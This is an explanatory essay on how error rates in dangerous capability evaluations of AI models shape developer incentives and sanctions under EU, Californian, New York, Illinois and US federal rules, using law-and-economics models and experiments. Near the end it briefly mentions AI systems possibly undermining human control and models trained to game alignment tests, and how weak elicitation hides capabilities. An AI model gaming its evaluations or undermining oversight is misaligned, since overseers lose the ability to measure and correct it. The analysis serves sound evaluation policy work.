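# How Error Rates in Dangerous Capability Evaluations Shape Developer Incentives and Sanctions

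## What the evaluations test and which penalties depend on them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run these tests on their most capable models before release. Governments have started to run their own, or to make companies publish their results. The results can determine whether and when a company releases a model, and what protections it adds first. In some places, they also affect whether the company has broken the law.

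The tests sometimes miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. Courts, tax inspectors and drug regulators make the same two kinds of mistake, and economists have long studied how such mistakes change the behaviour of those who face penalties. For example, a driver who expects a speeding ticket at any speed has no reason to slow down. AI developers may be in a similar position, though the rules they face are new, and most took effect in 2026 or will do so in 2027.

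### Testing capabilities and testing safeguards

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an August 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a believable route to harm, which an impressive skill may not do. The primer compares that route to a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs (trained staff, equipment, materials), while a lone amateur has few, and the model may supply some of the missing ones. Evaluators therefore want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. For example, a model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who can borrow the textbook.

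In one study that CSIS describes, people without expertise tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with a leading AI model and some with only the internet. The group with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. (If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about one in three of the model group did.) Other researchers tested work at the laboratory bench, in a trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025. They found no significant effect of AI on how many people finished the multistage work. Whether a model counts as dangerous can therefore depend on which stage of the work the evaluators choose to test.

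A safeguard evaluation tests whether the protections around a model stop people from using its dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer knows that its model can help with the virus protocol. It trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter that screens questions and answers. Testers then pose as malicious users. They reword the request, break it into innocent-looking pieces, or claim to work on vaccines, and they count how often they get usable help. A model that shows dangerous capabilities in a capability evaluation can still be fit for release if its safeguards hold up. However, the capability stays in the model, so a thief who copied it could try to remove the protections.

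Any result depends on elicitation, the evaluators' effort to bring out the most a model can do using prompts, tools, training and computing time. It also depends on the threshold, the score or finding that triggers a consequence. An evaluation *flags* a model that reaches the threshold and *clears* a model that does not. The words "pass" and "fail" are confusing here because a model that passes a hacking exam has shown that it can hack. In a safeguard evaluation, a flag means that the testers got past the safeguards.

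### The two errors

An evaluation gives a false alarm (a false positive) when it flags a model that is not dangerous, and a miss (a false negative) when it clears a dangerous one. α is the rate of false alarms and β is the rate of misses.

| | Dangerous model | Safe model |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation flags it** | Correct (share 1 − β of dangerous models) | False alarm (share α of safe models) |
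| **Evaluation clears it** | Miss (share β of dangerous models) | Correct (share 1 − α of safe models) |

Suppose 10 of 60 tested models are dangerous, so the base rate, the share of all tested models that are dangerous, is one in six. If evaluators flag 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 5 of the 50 safe ones, β is 0.2 and α is 0.1. α is a share of the safe models, not of the flagged ones. Of the 13 flagged models, 5 are safe, or about 38%.

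Now suppose that a developer receives a penalty if its model is flagged and none if it is cleared. The chance of a penalty is then 80% for a developer with a dangerous model and 10% for one with a safe model. The difference in penalty probability is 70 percentage points, or 1 − α − β in general.

Real evaluators cannot fill in the table so easily, because its columns describe what is true of a model, which the evaluation was supposed to find out. They have to estimate α and β from cases where better evidence turned up later, or from models whose abilities the testers already knew.

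Statisticians call the two errors "type I" and "type II", but researchers differ on which label goes with which error. In *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, an economics experiment about unreliable punishment, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) use type I for punishing the innocent and type II for letting the guilty go. They note that Harris (1970), Png (1986) and Polinsky and Shavell (2000), all writing on the economics of law, do the reverse.

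A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, the assumption one starts from, so its meaning depends on that assumption. Markussen and colleagues start from innocence, as a court does, so a type I error is a false alarm. In papers on drug approval, the regulator starts from the assumption that the drug does not work, so a type I error is the approval of a bad drug. This corresponds to an evaluation clearing a dangerous model, which is a miss. The terms "false alarm" and "miss" do not depend on the starting assumption.

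### Penalties on results and penalties on conduct

When an evaluation flags a model, the developer may face several consequences. A regulator may impose a fine. The government may block or delay the release, or force the developer to withdraw a model that people already use. The developer may have to add safeguards, which cost money to build and annoy legitimate users when they block harmless requests. Customers may also leave without any official action. All of these are penalties in the economic sense, because they leave the developer worse off for having been flagged, even if nobody meant them as punishment.

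Penalties have a useful effect called deterrence, which is that expecting a penalty makes a prohibited choice less attractive, such as releasing a dangerous model without protections. They can also cause harm through chilling, when people give up harmless or useful activity for fear of a mistaken penalty. For example, a company might drop a model for vaccine research because evaluators could mistake its knowledge of viruses for a weapons risk.

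How far evaluation errors produce either effect depends on what the rule punishes. For example, a health department can close a restaurant because a laboratory found salmonella in a sample from the kitchen, and can also fine it for keeping no record of fridge temperatures. If the laboratory mixes up its samples, a clean restaurant closes, and the owner could have done nothing to prevent it. But the owner can always avoid the fine by keeping the record.

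Rules for AI divide the same way. Some penalize a developer for results, meaning what a test found, and others for conduct, meaning that the developer did not test, did not report, or broke its own stated policy. With a penalty on results, α and β directly affect the developer's expected costs, because a false alarm leads to a penalty for the developer of a safe model and a miss spares the developer of a dangerous one. With a penalty on conduct, a developer who tests and reports honestly owes nothing, even if the test was wrong. Officials can still misjudge the conduct, but that error has its own rate. A penalty on conduct does not by itself keep any dangerous model off the market, since a company could publish an alarming result and release the model the next day.

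Penalties for conduct can also depend on test results. Suppose a company has promised not to release any flagged model without stronger safeguards, and the law punishes broken promises. The promise applies only once a test has flagged a model, so errors in the test can still affect whether the company is penalized.

### What existing rules punish

| Rule | In force | What it attaches a consequence to | Largest fine | Kind |
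|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or access, ignoring a requested measure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines on conduct; restriction or recall can follow a result |
| California SB 53 | 2026 | Not publishing, not reporting, false statements, breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | Conduct |
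| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million | Conduct |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | 1 January 2027, main duties 2028 | The same, plus not having an independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Conduct |
| US executive order of June 2026 | June 2026, voluntary | A government finding about cyber capabilities | None | Results, through delay |
| Companies' own policies | Varies | A flagged capability | None of their own | Results, self-imposed |

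**European Union.** The AI Act carries by far the largest fines. For providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, the European Commission's *Article 101* page lists a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Before it can fine a provider, the Commission, the EU's executive, must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

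ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds for the fine. A provider may have infringed the Act's provisions, or failed to answer a request for information properly, or refused the Commission access to the model for an evaluation, or failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. A bad test result is not among them. Article 93 nonetheless gives results considerable weight. Under it the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk after an evaluation has raised serious concern, and can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The fine punishes disobedience, but the request itself may rest on a test. A provider that obeys after a false alarm pays no fine and still loses its market for a while, or bears the cost of safeguards it did not need, unless it contests the decision with success.

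Evaluation results also matter at an earlier point in the European system. The Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. The European Commission may add a model to that group based on several criteria, including its number of users, its access to tools and evaluations of its capabilities. This classification is not a punishment, but it gives developers a reason to prefer modest scores, because a high score can help bring about the extra duties.

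California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Its fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere does not count, so the statute in effect includes the idea of uplift.

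SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, its own capability thresholds and what it does when a model reaches them. The law does not set a score above which a company may not release a model. When a developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or report, making materially false statements, or not following its framework. For a company at the revenue floor for large developers, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

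The rule on false statements does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that tested properly, missed a danger and told the public its model was safe has therefore not violated it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, so the burden of proof (who must show what, and how strongly, before a consequence follows) falls first on the state.

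In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the California law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law has them devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. Both arguments are reasonable while nobody knows the error rates well, but they leave open what should happen when a company discloses, truthfully and on time, that its model is dangerous.

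New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, on the same grounds as in California. An earlier version set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

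Illinois uses New York's penalty amounts, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, a large developer also violates the law if it fails to have an independent third party audit its compliance. Running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit begin only in 2028. The auditor's fee must not depend on what the audit finds.

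In Illinois, the auditor determines whether the developer substantially complied with the framework requirements and reviews its internal controls. The auditor does not judge whether the model is dangerous, so a developer with a weak test and excellent documentation could receive a favorable audit.

**The US federal government.** The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 works quite differently from the state laws. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains that the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, assesses a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" against classified benchmarks and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The resulting delay therefore depends on the result of the assessment.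 The order does not define "trusted partners" or specify when, if ever, everyone else gets the model.

On paper, all of this is voluntary. The order rests on no statute and expressly rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In early August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that officials had completed the testing framework. The administration has not published it, so outsiders cannot see where the threshold lies or estimate how often the tests err.

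Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the word "voluntary" has lost its meaning. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, but its main evidence is public events. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested it. The wider launch was approved on 8 July, twelve days later. The think tank infers that OpenAI agreed because of what had just happened to Anthropic, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only the request. Still, a developer planning its next release would be unwise to treat the government's view of its model as only advice.

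**Companies' own policies.** Large developers had safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, before any of these laws. These policies generally set capability levels and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. The company imposes these safeguards on itself in response to evaluation results. For years, only reputation, staff and customers held a company to its commitments, and it could rewrite the policy whenever it liked.

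The state laws have changed that in part. A California developer can still amend its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But breaking a commitment while it stands is a violation, and the evaluation's result determines whether the commitment applies. A company can therefore be in breach for releasing a harmless model without the promised safeguards after a false alarm, yet still comply with its framework if it releases a dangerous model that the evaluation missed.

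## How errors change the effect of a penalty

A developer that knows evaluations can be wrong must consider what it gains from spending on safety. Economists who study law enforcement have a formula for when such spending is worthwhile despite these errors. They developed it for offences like drunk driving and disagree about how far it holds.

### When safety pays

Suppose a developer can make its model safe at a cost of c, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. A flag costs the developer F, including fines, delays and lost customers. Suppose also that evaluators test every model, that customers pay the same for a safe model as for a dangerous one, and that the developer decides by comparing expected costs.

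If the developer pays for safety, it spends c and runs a risk α of a false alarm, so its expected cost is c + αF. If it skips safety, evaluators flag the model with probability 1 − β, so its expected cost is (1 − β)F. Safety is at least as cheap when

c + αF ≤ (1 − β)F

or, after subtracting αF from both sides,

c ≤ (1 − α − β)F.

The most a developer will spend on safety is therefore the penalty multiplied by the difference between the probabilities of being penalized for a dangerous model and for a safe one. Equal increases in α and β reduce that amount equally. A higher β weakens deterrence because a developer with a dangerous model is more likely to escape the penalty. A higher α weakens it because a developer gains less from making its model safe if it may be penalized anyway. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) derives the same condition, using a roadside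 blood-alcohol test as an example, and credits Png (1986) with first stressing that mistaken convictions weaken deterrence.

Suppose safety costs a developer c = €60 million. With a perfect test, a penalty of €60 million is just enough to make safety worth paying for. With a fairly good test, where α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, the probability of a penalty is 0.6 higher for an unsafe developer than for a safe one, so the penalty F must be at least €100 million. At that minimum, a safe developer expects to lose €10 million to false alarms. With a poor test, where α is 0.3 and β is 0.5, the difference in probability is only 0.2, so F must be at least €300 million. The safe developer then expects to lose €90 million to false alarms, which is more than it spent on safety.

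If the error rates α and β add up to 1, evaluators flag safe and dangerous models equally often, so no penalty, however large, gives developers an incentive to make their models safe. If they add up to more than 1, evaluators flag safe models more often than dangerous ones, and a penalty would reward developers for skipping safety.

Regulators may also test only some models. If they test half of them at random, F must double to keep the same deterrence. Regulators also rarely know c. Polinsky and Shavell propose setting F so that (1 − α − β)F equals the average harm from the offence. Developers then pay for safety whenever it costs less than the harm it prevents. If a dangerous release does €200 million of harm on average, F is about €333 million with the fairly good test and €1 billion with the poor one.

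### Whether to release at all

A developer can also decide not to release a model. A developer with a safe model releases it only if the profit before safety costs and penalties exceeds c + αF. This threshold is €70 million with the fairly good test and a penalty of €100 million, and €150 million with the poor test and a penalty of €300 million. If the model would bring in €100 million of such profit, the developer therefore releases it in the first case but not in the second.

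The table keeps c at €60 million and sets F at the lowest level that makes safety pay.

| α | β | Lowest F | Safe developer's expected penalty | Profit needed to release a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | €60 million | €0 | €60 million |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | €100 million | €10 million | €70 million |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | €100 million | €30 million | €90 million |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | €300 million | €90 million | €150 million |
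| 0.45 | 0.45 | €600 million | €270 million | €330 million |

Swapping a false positive rate (α) of 0.1 and a miss rate (β) of 0.3 leaves the required penalty (F) unchanged but triples a safe developer's expected loss. Both errors have the same effect on the choice between a safe and a dangerous release, but they differ in their effect on whether to release at all. Misses increase a safe developer's expected loss only because regulators have to raise F to make up for them.

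Raising the penalty F increases both deterrence and chilling, and the test's error rates determine how much it increases each. With the fairly good test, each extra euro of penalty adds 60 cents to what a developer will spend on safety and 10 cents to a safe developer's expected loss. With the poor test, it adds only 20 cents to safety spending and 30 cents to the safe developer's expected loss. A government that raises the penalty while using a poor test therefore does more to drive safe developers away than to make dangerous ones spend on safety.

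Some developers may have no way to make a model safe. They release it if the profit exceeds the expected penalty, (1 − β)F. The rate of false alarms does not affect this decision, because a developer that releases nothing has nothing for evaluators to flag. If β is 0.3 and the model would earn €500 million, F must be at least about €714 million to keep it off the market.

### When the penalty has a ceiling

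A company can't pay more than it owns. Polinsky and Shavell note that deterrence is too weak when an offender's wealth is less than the harm, even if enforcement never fails. Errors make this worse. If F can't exceed a ceiling K, safety pays only when α + β is at most 1 − c/K. For a start-up worth €80 million with a safety cost of €60 million, safety pays only if the two error rates total at most 0.25. They total 0.4 with the fairly good test, so the start-up would skip safety even if a flag meant losing everything.

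A legal maximum has the same effect. If a flag led to the €600 million fine that the EU's AI Act allows for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, safety work costing €60 million would be worth the expense even with error rates totalling 0.9. California's maximum of $1 million per violation could not by itself justify safety work costing more than $1 million, even with a perfect test. Both laws mainly fine conduct, so the comparison only shows how fines of these sizes could affect incentives if they depended on test results. Lost customers and delays could make the total cost of a flag much larger.

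If a flagged model is banned from release, F is the profit that the developer loses, so the penalty is larger for more valuable models. Suppose a model would earn €80 million and evaluators use the fairly good test. A developer that spends €60 million on safety has a 90% chance of earning €80 million, so it expects to gain €12 million. If it skips safety, it has a 30% chance of earning the same amount and expects to gain €24 million, so skipping safety is more profitable even with the ban.

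The ceiling matters even more if a regulator avoids relying on tests by waiting until a model causes harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of a leak that would do $10 million of damage. A fine for using the tank has to be only $1 million, but a fine imposed only after a leak has to be $10 million, which the owner may not have. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing €1 billion of harm. With the fairly good test, a penalty of about €167 million at release would match the expected harm. A penalty after the event would have to be €1 billion, even if investigators never made a mistake. This is a good argument for acting on imperfect tests when the possible harm is greater than a developer's assets.

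### Subsidies and better tests

To counter chilling, Png proposed combining the higher penalty with a subsidy for taking part in the activity. In the example, the government could pay €10 million to every developer that submits a model to the fairly good test and releases it. The subsidy cancels the safe developer's expected loss from false alarms. A developer with a dangerous model receives the same €10 million, so the subsidy doesn't change the gap between the two choices or weaken deterrence.

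If every developer is safe and F consists entirely of fines, the fines cover the subsidy, since one developer in ten pays €100 million. But if F consists of delays and lost sales, the government collects nothing and taxpayers have to fund the subsidy. The amount also has to depend on the model's chance of being flagged. Otherwise, a company could submit a feeble model that no evaluator would flag and collect €10 million. With the poor test, the subsidy would have to be €90 million per model, which would be hard to defend in public when much of it goes to large technology companies.

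A more accurate test both strengthens deterrence and reduces the chilling of useful activity. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analysed why reducing errors is worthwhile and how errors affect the best size and probability of a penalty. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) summarizes one of its points as being that errors discourage people from socially useful activities.

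The value of a more accurate test depends on whether anyone receives the money a developer loses to the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell treat a fine as costless to society because the money only changes hands. On that view, replacing the poor test with the fairly good one helps mainly because developers would no longer withhold safe models that would earn between €70 million and €150 million. But nobody receives the money a developer loses when a release is delayed. If F consists of such losses, the better test saves an average of €80 million for each safe model that developers would release under either test. It would be worth paying up to that amount per model for the improvement, before counting what users lose while they wait.

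### Whether the two errors are really equivalent

The formula assumes that losing a euro hurts every developer equally. Rizzolli and Stanca drop that assumption. People who dislike risk feel a loss more when they have less, and an innocent person is poorer than a thief who has kept the stolen money. A mistaken punishment therefore hurts the innocent person more than a mistaken acquittal helps the thief, so false alarms weaken deterrence more than misses do.

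A safe developer is poorer than a dangerous one because it has spent c on safety. If each halving of a company's assets hurts it equally, a false alarm matters about 21% more than a miss for a company with €400 million, safety costs of €60 million and a penalty of €100 million. For a company with €20 billion and the same safety costs and penalty, the difference is about 0.3%. Risk aversion may therefore matter a good deal for a start-up, but it hardly changes the calculation for a very large company.

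Other explanations for the same imbalance are psychological. *In Dubio Pro Reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2013) adds loss aversion (minding a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain), distorted views of probability, and emotions such as shame and indignation to the standard model. It concludes that several of these factors make mistaken convictions more damaging than mistaken acquittals.

Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, points out that a criminal record is weaker evidence of guilt when courts often convict the innocent. The same could happen to a flag. In the earlier example of 60 models, 5 of the 13 flagged models were safe. If α were 0.3 instead of 0.1, 15 of 23 would be safe, and customers would have little reason to leave a developer over a flag. F would then fall, even though the formula requires a higher F when α rises.

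Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, also disputes the equivalence and argues that some mistaken convictions don't weaken deterrence. He separates mistakes about the act from mistakes about identity. If a camera overstates a car's speed, a careful driver is fined for an offence that never happened, whereas if the police misread a number plate, a driver is fined for someone else's speeding. Slowing down doesn't reduce the risk of being fined for someone else's speeding. Careful and careless drivers share that risk, so it doesn't affect their choice of whether to speed.

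Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that when the police punish the wrong person, the guilty one goes free. In their example, offenders have a 50% chance of paying a $50 fine, so the expected fine of $25 deters anyone who would gain less than that. If everyone, guilty or innocent, also has a 10% chance of being fined for somebody else's crime, then by Lando's argument the threshold stays at $25. But if these mistakes lower an offender's chance of punishment for their own crime from 50% to 40%, the threshold falls to $20. Lando had considered this effect and thought it small. He calculated that, even on generous assumptions, eliminating all wrongful convictions would raise the expected penalty by only about three percentage points.

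This dispute matters little for evaluations before release. The developer hands over the model, so evaluators know whose it is, and their errors are mistakes about the act. Mistakes about identity could occur after a cyberattack if investigators traced it to the wrong company's model. Lando also argues that such risks are tiny because many people share them, but few companies would share this one. If only five companies had a capable model and investigators blamed the wrong one in a tenth of cases, each innocent company would have a 2.5% chance of being blamed for a given attack.

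Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, add an argument that does matter for AI rules. When the penalty depends on harm, people who obey the law seldom end up in court, so mistaken convictions affect people's choices less than mistaken acquittals do. Suppose 20% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones are involved in a serious incident, and investigators then wrongly blame 30% of those safe models and wrongly excuse 30% of those dangerous ones. Being dangerous raises a model's chance of a penalty by 13.7 percentage points. If wrongful blame rises to 50%, the difference falls only to 13.5 points. If wrongful excuses rise to 50% instead, it falls to 9.7 points.

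The equivalence is therefore most plausible for a test that every model must take before release, and it fails for penalties that follow an incident. This suggests that regulators should worry more about false alarms in pre-release tests than in incident investigations.

The formula also treats safety as a yes-or-no choice. Lando accepts the traditional view for such choices, but a driver can choose how much to slow down. Someone who drives well below the limit is less likely to get a mistaken ticket, so a moderately unreliable camera can make people drive too slowly. When the camera is very unreliable, slowing down does little to prevent a mistaken ticket, and drivers may speed up.

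A developer could respond the same way. Suppose the penalty F is €100 million, and another €5 million of work would reduce the developer's risk of a false alarm from 10% to 2%. The work would save €8 million in expected penalties, so the developer would do it, even if that makes its already safe model less useful to biologists. The risk of false alarms then leads to more caution than the law intended.

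### Two laboratory experiments

Courts seldom learn how many innocent people they convict, so economists have run experiments in which they set the error rates themselves. Rizzolli and Stanca recruited 192 students in Milan. Each decided whether to steal €10 from another participant, knowing how likely they were to be fined €10 if they stole and how likely if they did not.

In the first study, 48 students faced each set of error rates in turn. With no errors, 29% stole, although stealing gained them nothing on average. When both error rates were 25%, 77% stole. The share was 81% with a 50% chance of a miss and no false alarms, and 87% with a 50% chance of a false alarm and no misses. Both kinds of error clearly and greatly weakened deterrence, but the gap between 81% and 87% was too small to rule out chance with much confidence.

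The second study used 144 new students, who each made one decision. In the first two groups, 75% stole when misses were possible and 92% stole when false alarms were. Each group had 36 students, so this is a difference of six people. For the other two groups, Rizzolli and Stanca changed how much money the students started with. When those facing misses started with nothing, 94% stole, and when those facing false alarms started with €20, 78% did. Theft therefore varied with the amounts of money at stake, as risk aversion would predict. The researchers found no sign that students reacted to the injustice of a false alarm itself.

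Markussen and colleagues put 390 first-year economics students in Copenhagen into groups of five. Each student received 20 points and chose how many to put into a shared fund. Every point in the fund gave each member 0.3 points, so contributions benefited the group, but each student did better by keeping their points. The experimenters fined students 60% or 80% of the points they kept. Without errors, the 80% fine made contributing more profitable than keeping points, and students contributed 17.3 points on average.

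The researchers next introduced either misses or false alarms, at a rate of 25% or 50%. Contributions fell by between 23% and 42%. Both types of error reduced contributions by about the same amount, except when the fine was 80% and the error rate 50%, where students contributed 1.7 points more with misses than with false alarms. In all but one combination of fine, error type and error rate, students ended up with less money than when there were no fines.

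That last result is a reason for caution about delays and withdrawals. The fines went to the experimenter, so the group lost that money, much as a developer and its users lose the value of a postponed release. But the error rates were high, and with a more accurate test the fines might well have been worth their cost.

Markussen and colleagues also let students bid for the kind of error their group would face. On average, students preferred misses. At a 25% error rate, they would pay 3.8 points for misses when the fine was lower and 4.6 when it was higher, close to the 3 and 4 points expected from purely self-interested students. AI companies have the same financial reason to prefer a test that misses dangers, even if their own models are safe, so their opinion on which errors a test should avoid is poor evidence of what is good for the public.

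Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to apply a fine, but in an earlier experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2009), described by Markussen and colleagues, one participant acted as the punisher. Punishers punished less often when the information could wrongly implicate contributors, and contributions then fell faster. Officials who distrust a test may also hesitate to impose penalties, which would weaken deterrence more than the formula implies.

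### What carries over to large AI companies

The basic condition assumes only that people compare costs and that being safe changes their chance of a penalty. A company with lawyers and a finance department probably fits those assumptions better than a student with €10 at stake. Some students in the experiments behaved well even when it cost them money, and AI companies adopted safety policies before any law required them, so both have motives outside the formula. A weak penalty may therefore do less damage than the formula implies, at least while those motives last.

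The small number of companies makes a bigger difference. A faulty speed camera spreads its errors over many drivers, and the police can see whether average speeds fall. A company that releases four major models a year, all safe, has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm that year if the false alarm rate, α, is 0.1 and the errors are independent. Regulators see too few releases to tell whether a penalty is working. Deterring most offenders is a reasonable aim for speeding, but may not be enough when one dangerous release could cause a catastrophe.

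The students knew the exact error rates, but AI companies have to guess them. For example, companies can't inspect the classified benchmarks that the US government uses to assess cyber capabilities. Deterrence depends on the error rates that companies believe in. Rizzolli and Stanca cite an argument by Ehrlich (1982) that a wrongful conviction can strengthen deterrence if onlookers believe it is correct. Similarly, a false alarm at one company could frighten its rivals into spending more on safety if they believe the flagged model was dangerous. But AI researchers move between companies and talk to each other, so the rivals might soon learn that the alarm was false.

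## Why evaluations miss dangerous capabilities

Nobody has measured β, the rate of misses, for a dangerous capability evaluation. Doctors measure how often a medical test misses a disease by running it on patients known to have the disease and counting the negative results. Evaluators have no comparable group of AI models known to be dangerous. The surest proof that a model is dangerous would be its use to cause severe harm, which the evaluations are meant to prevent.

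A regulator can't work out how large a penalty has to be without knowing β. For the fairly good test in the earlier example, if β were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the lowest effective penalty would double to €200 million.

Researchers give a model more computing time or better tools and see how far its score rises, count how many test questions concern each danger, and look for weak points in a developer's argument that its model is safe. None of these methods measures β, the share of dangerous models that a test misses. A higher score on a second attempt shows that the first test underestimated the model, but that causes a miss only if the threshold lies between the two scores. Suppose the threshold is 20%, and a rushed test lowers the scores of ten dangerous models by 15 points each. If two of them would score between 20% and 35% in a thorough test, and the rest would score higher, the rushed test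 misses those two and β is 0.2. If all ten would score above 50%, it misses none.

There are few measures, even indirect ones, of the danger that a model will act against its developer. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests.

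### Too little computing time

Researchers have measured weak elicitation better than any other cause of misses. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, uses tokens (words or pieces of words) as it reads and writes. Evaluators usually cap the tokens per attempt to keep tests affordable and comparable. If the agent hits the cap before it finishes, they record a failure, though it might have succeeded with a higher cap.

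The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried raising the token cap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with the security company Irregular, in which recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

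AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If the gain per doubling were constant, it would cross a 20% threshold at about 14 million tokens, and evaluators who stopped at 10 million would judge it to be below the threshold. An attacker with one target wouldn't need to spend much to use the larger budget. At the 50-million cap, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Evaluators pay more in total because they need many tasks and several attempts at each.

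AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why a cap on tokens hides the most serious abilities first. The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in step with the time a skilled person would need. A minute of human work takes thousands of tokens, an hour takes millions, and a week takes billions. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

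The token cap also distorts estimates of how fast models improve. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long it takes a human, and tracks the length at which models succeed 80% of the time. In February 2026, using a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. With a cap of 50 million, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. A government that planned its safeguards around the estimate from the lower cap would have expected dangerous abilities later than they were likely to arrive.

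In another experiment, AISI ran seven models on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement.

| Test | Smaller budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Change |
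|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks, best models | 2.5 million | 50 million | Task length rises from about 2 to 14 hours |
| Two simulated network attacks | 10 million | 100 million | Up to 59% better |
| Software engineering | 1 million | 10 million | About 25% better |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million | 5 to 10 million | About 22% better |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | Usual budget | Far above usual | Little or none |

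HealthBench is an important exception. AISI's explanation is that computing time helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. So it would be a mistake to apply the cyber figures to biology, where checking an idea may take weeks in a laboratory. Short tests probably miss less capability in biology, but nobody has shown how much less.

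### Too few tools and too little time to test

Evaluators can also underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or instructions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by the non-profit METR that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation, which includes tools and instructions, changed the results much more than differences between versions of a model did. An old model with good tools could therefore look more dangerous than a new one without them.

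Outside evaluators often have to work quickly. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A test can be weak without anyone intending it, although a developer can also choose to test weakly.

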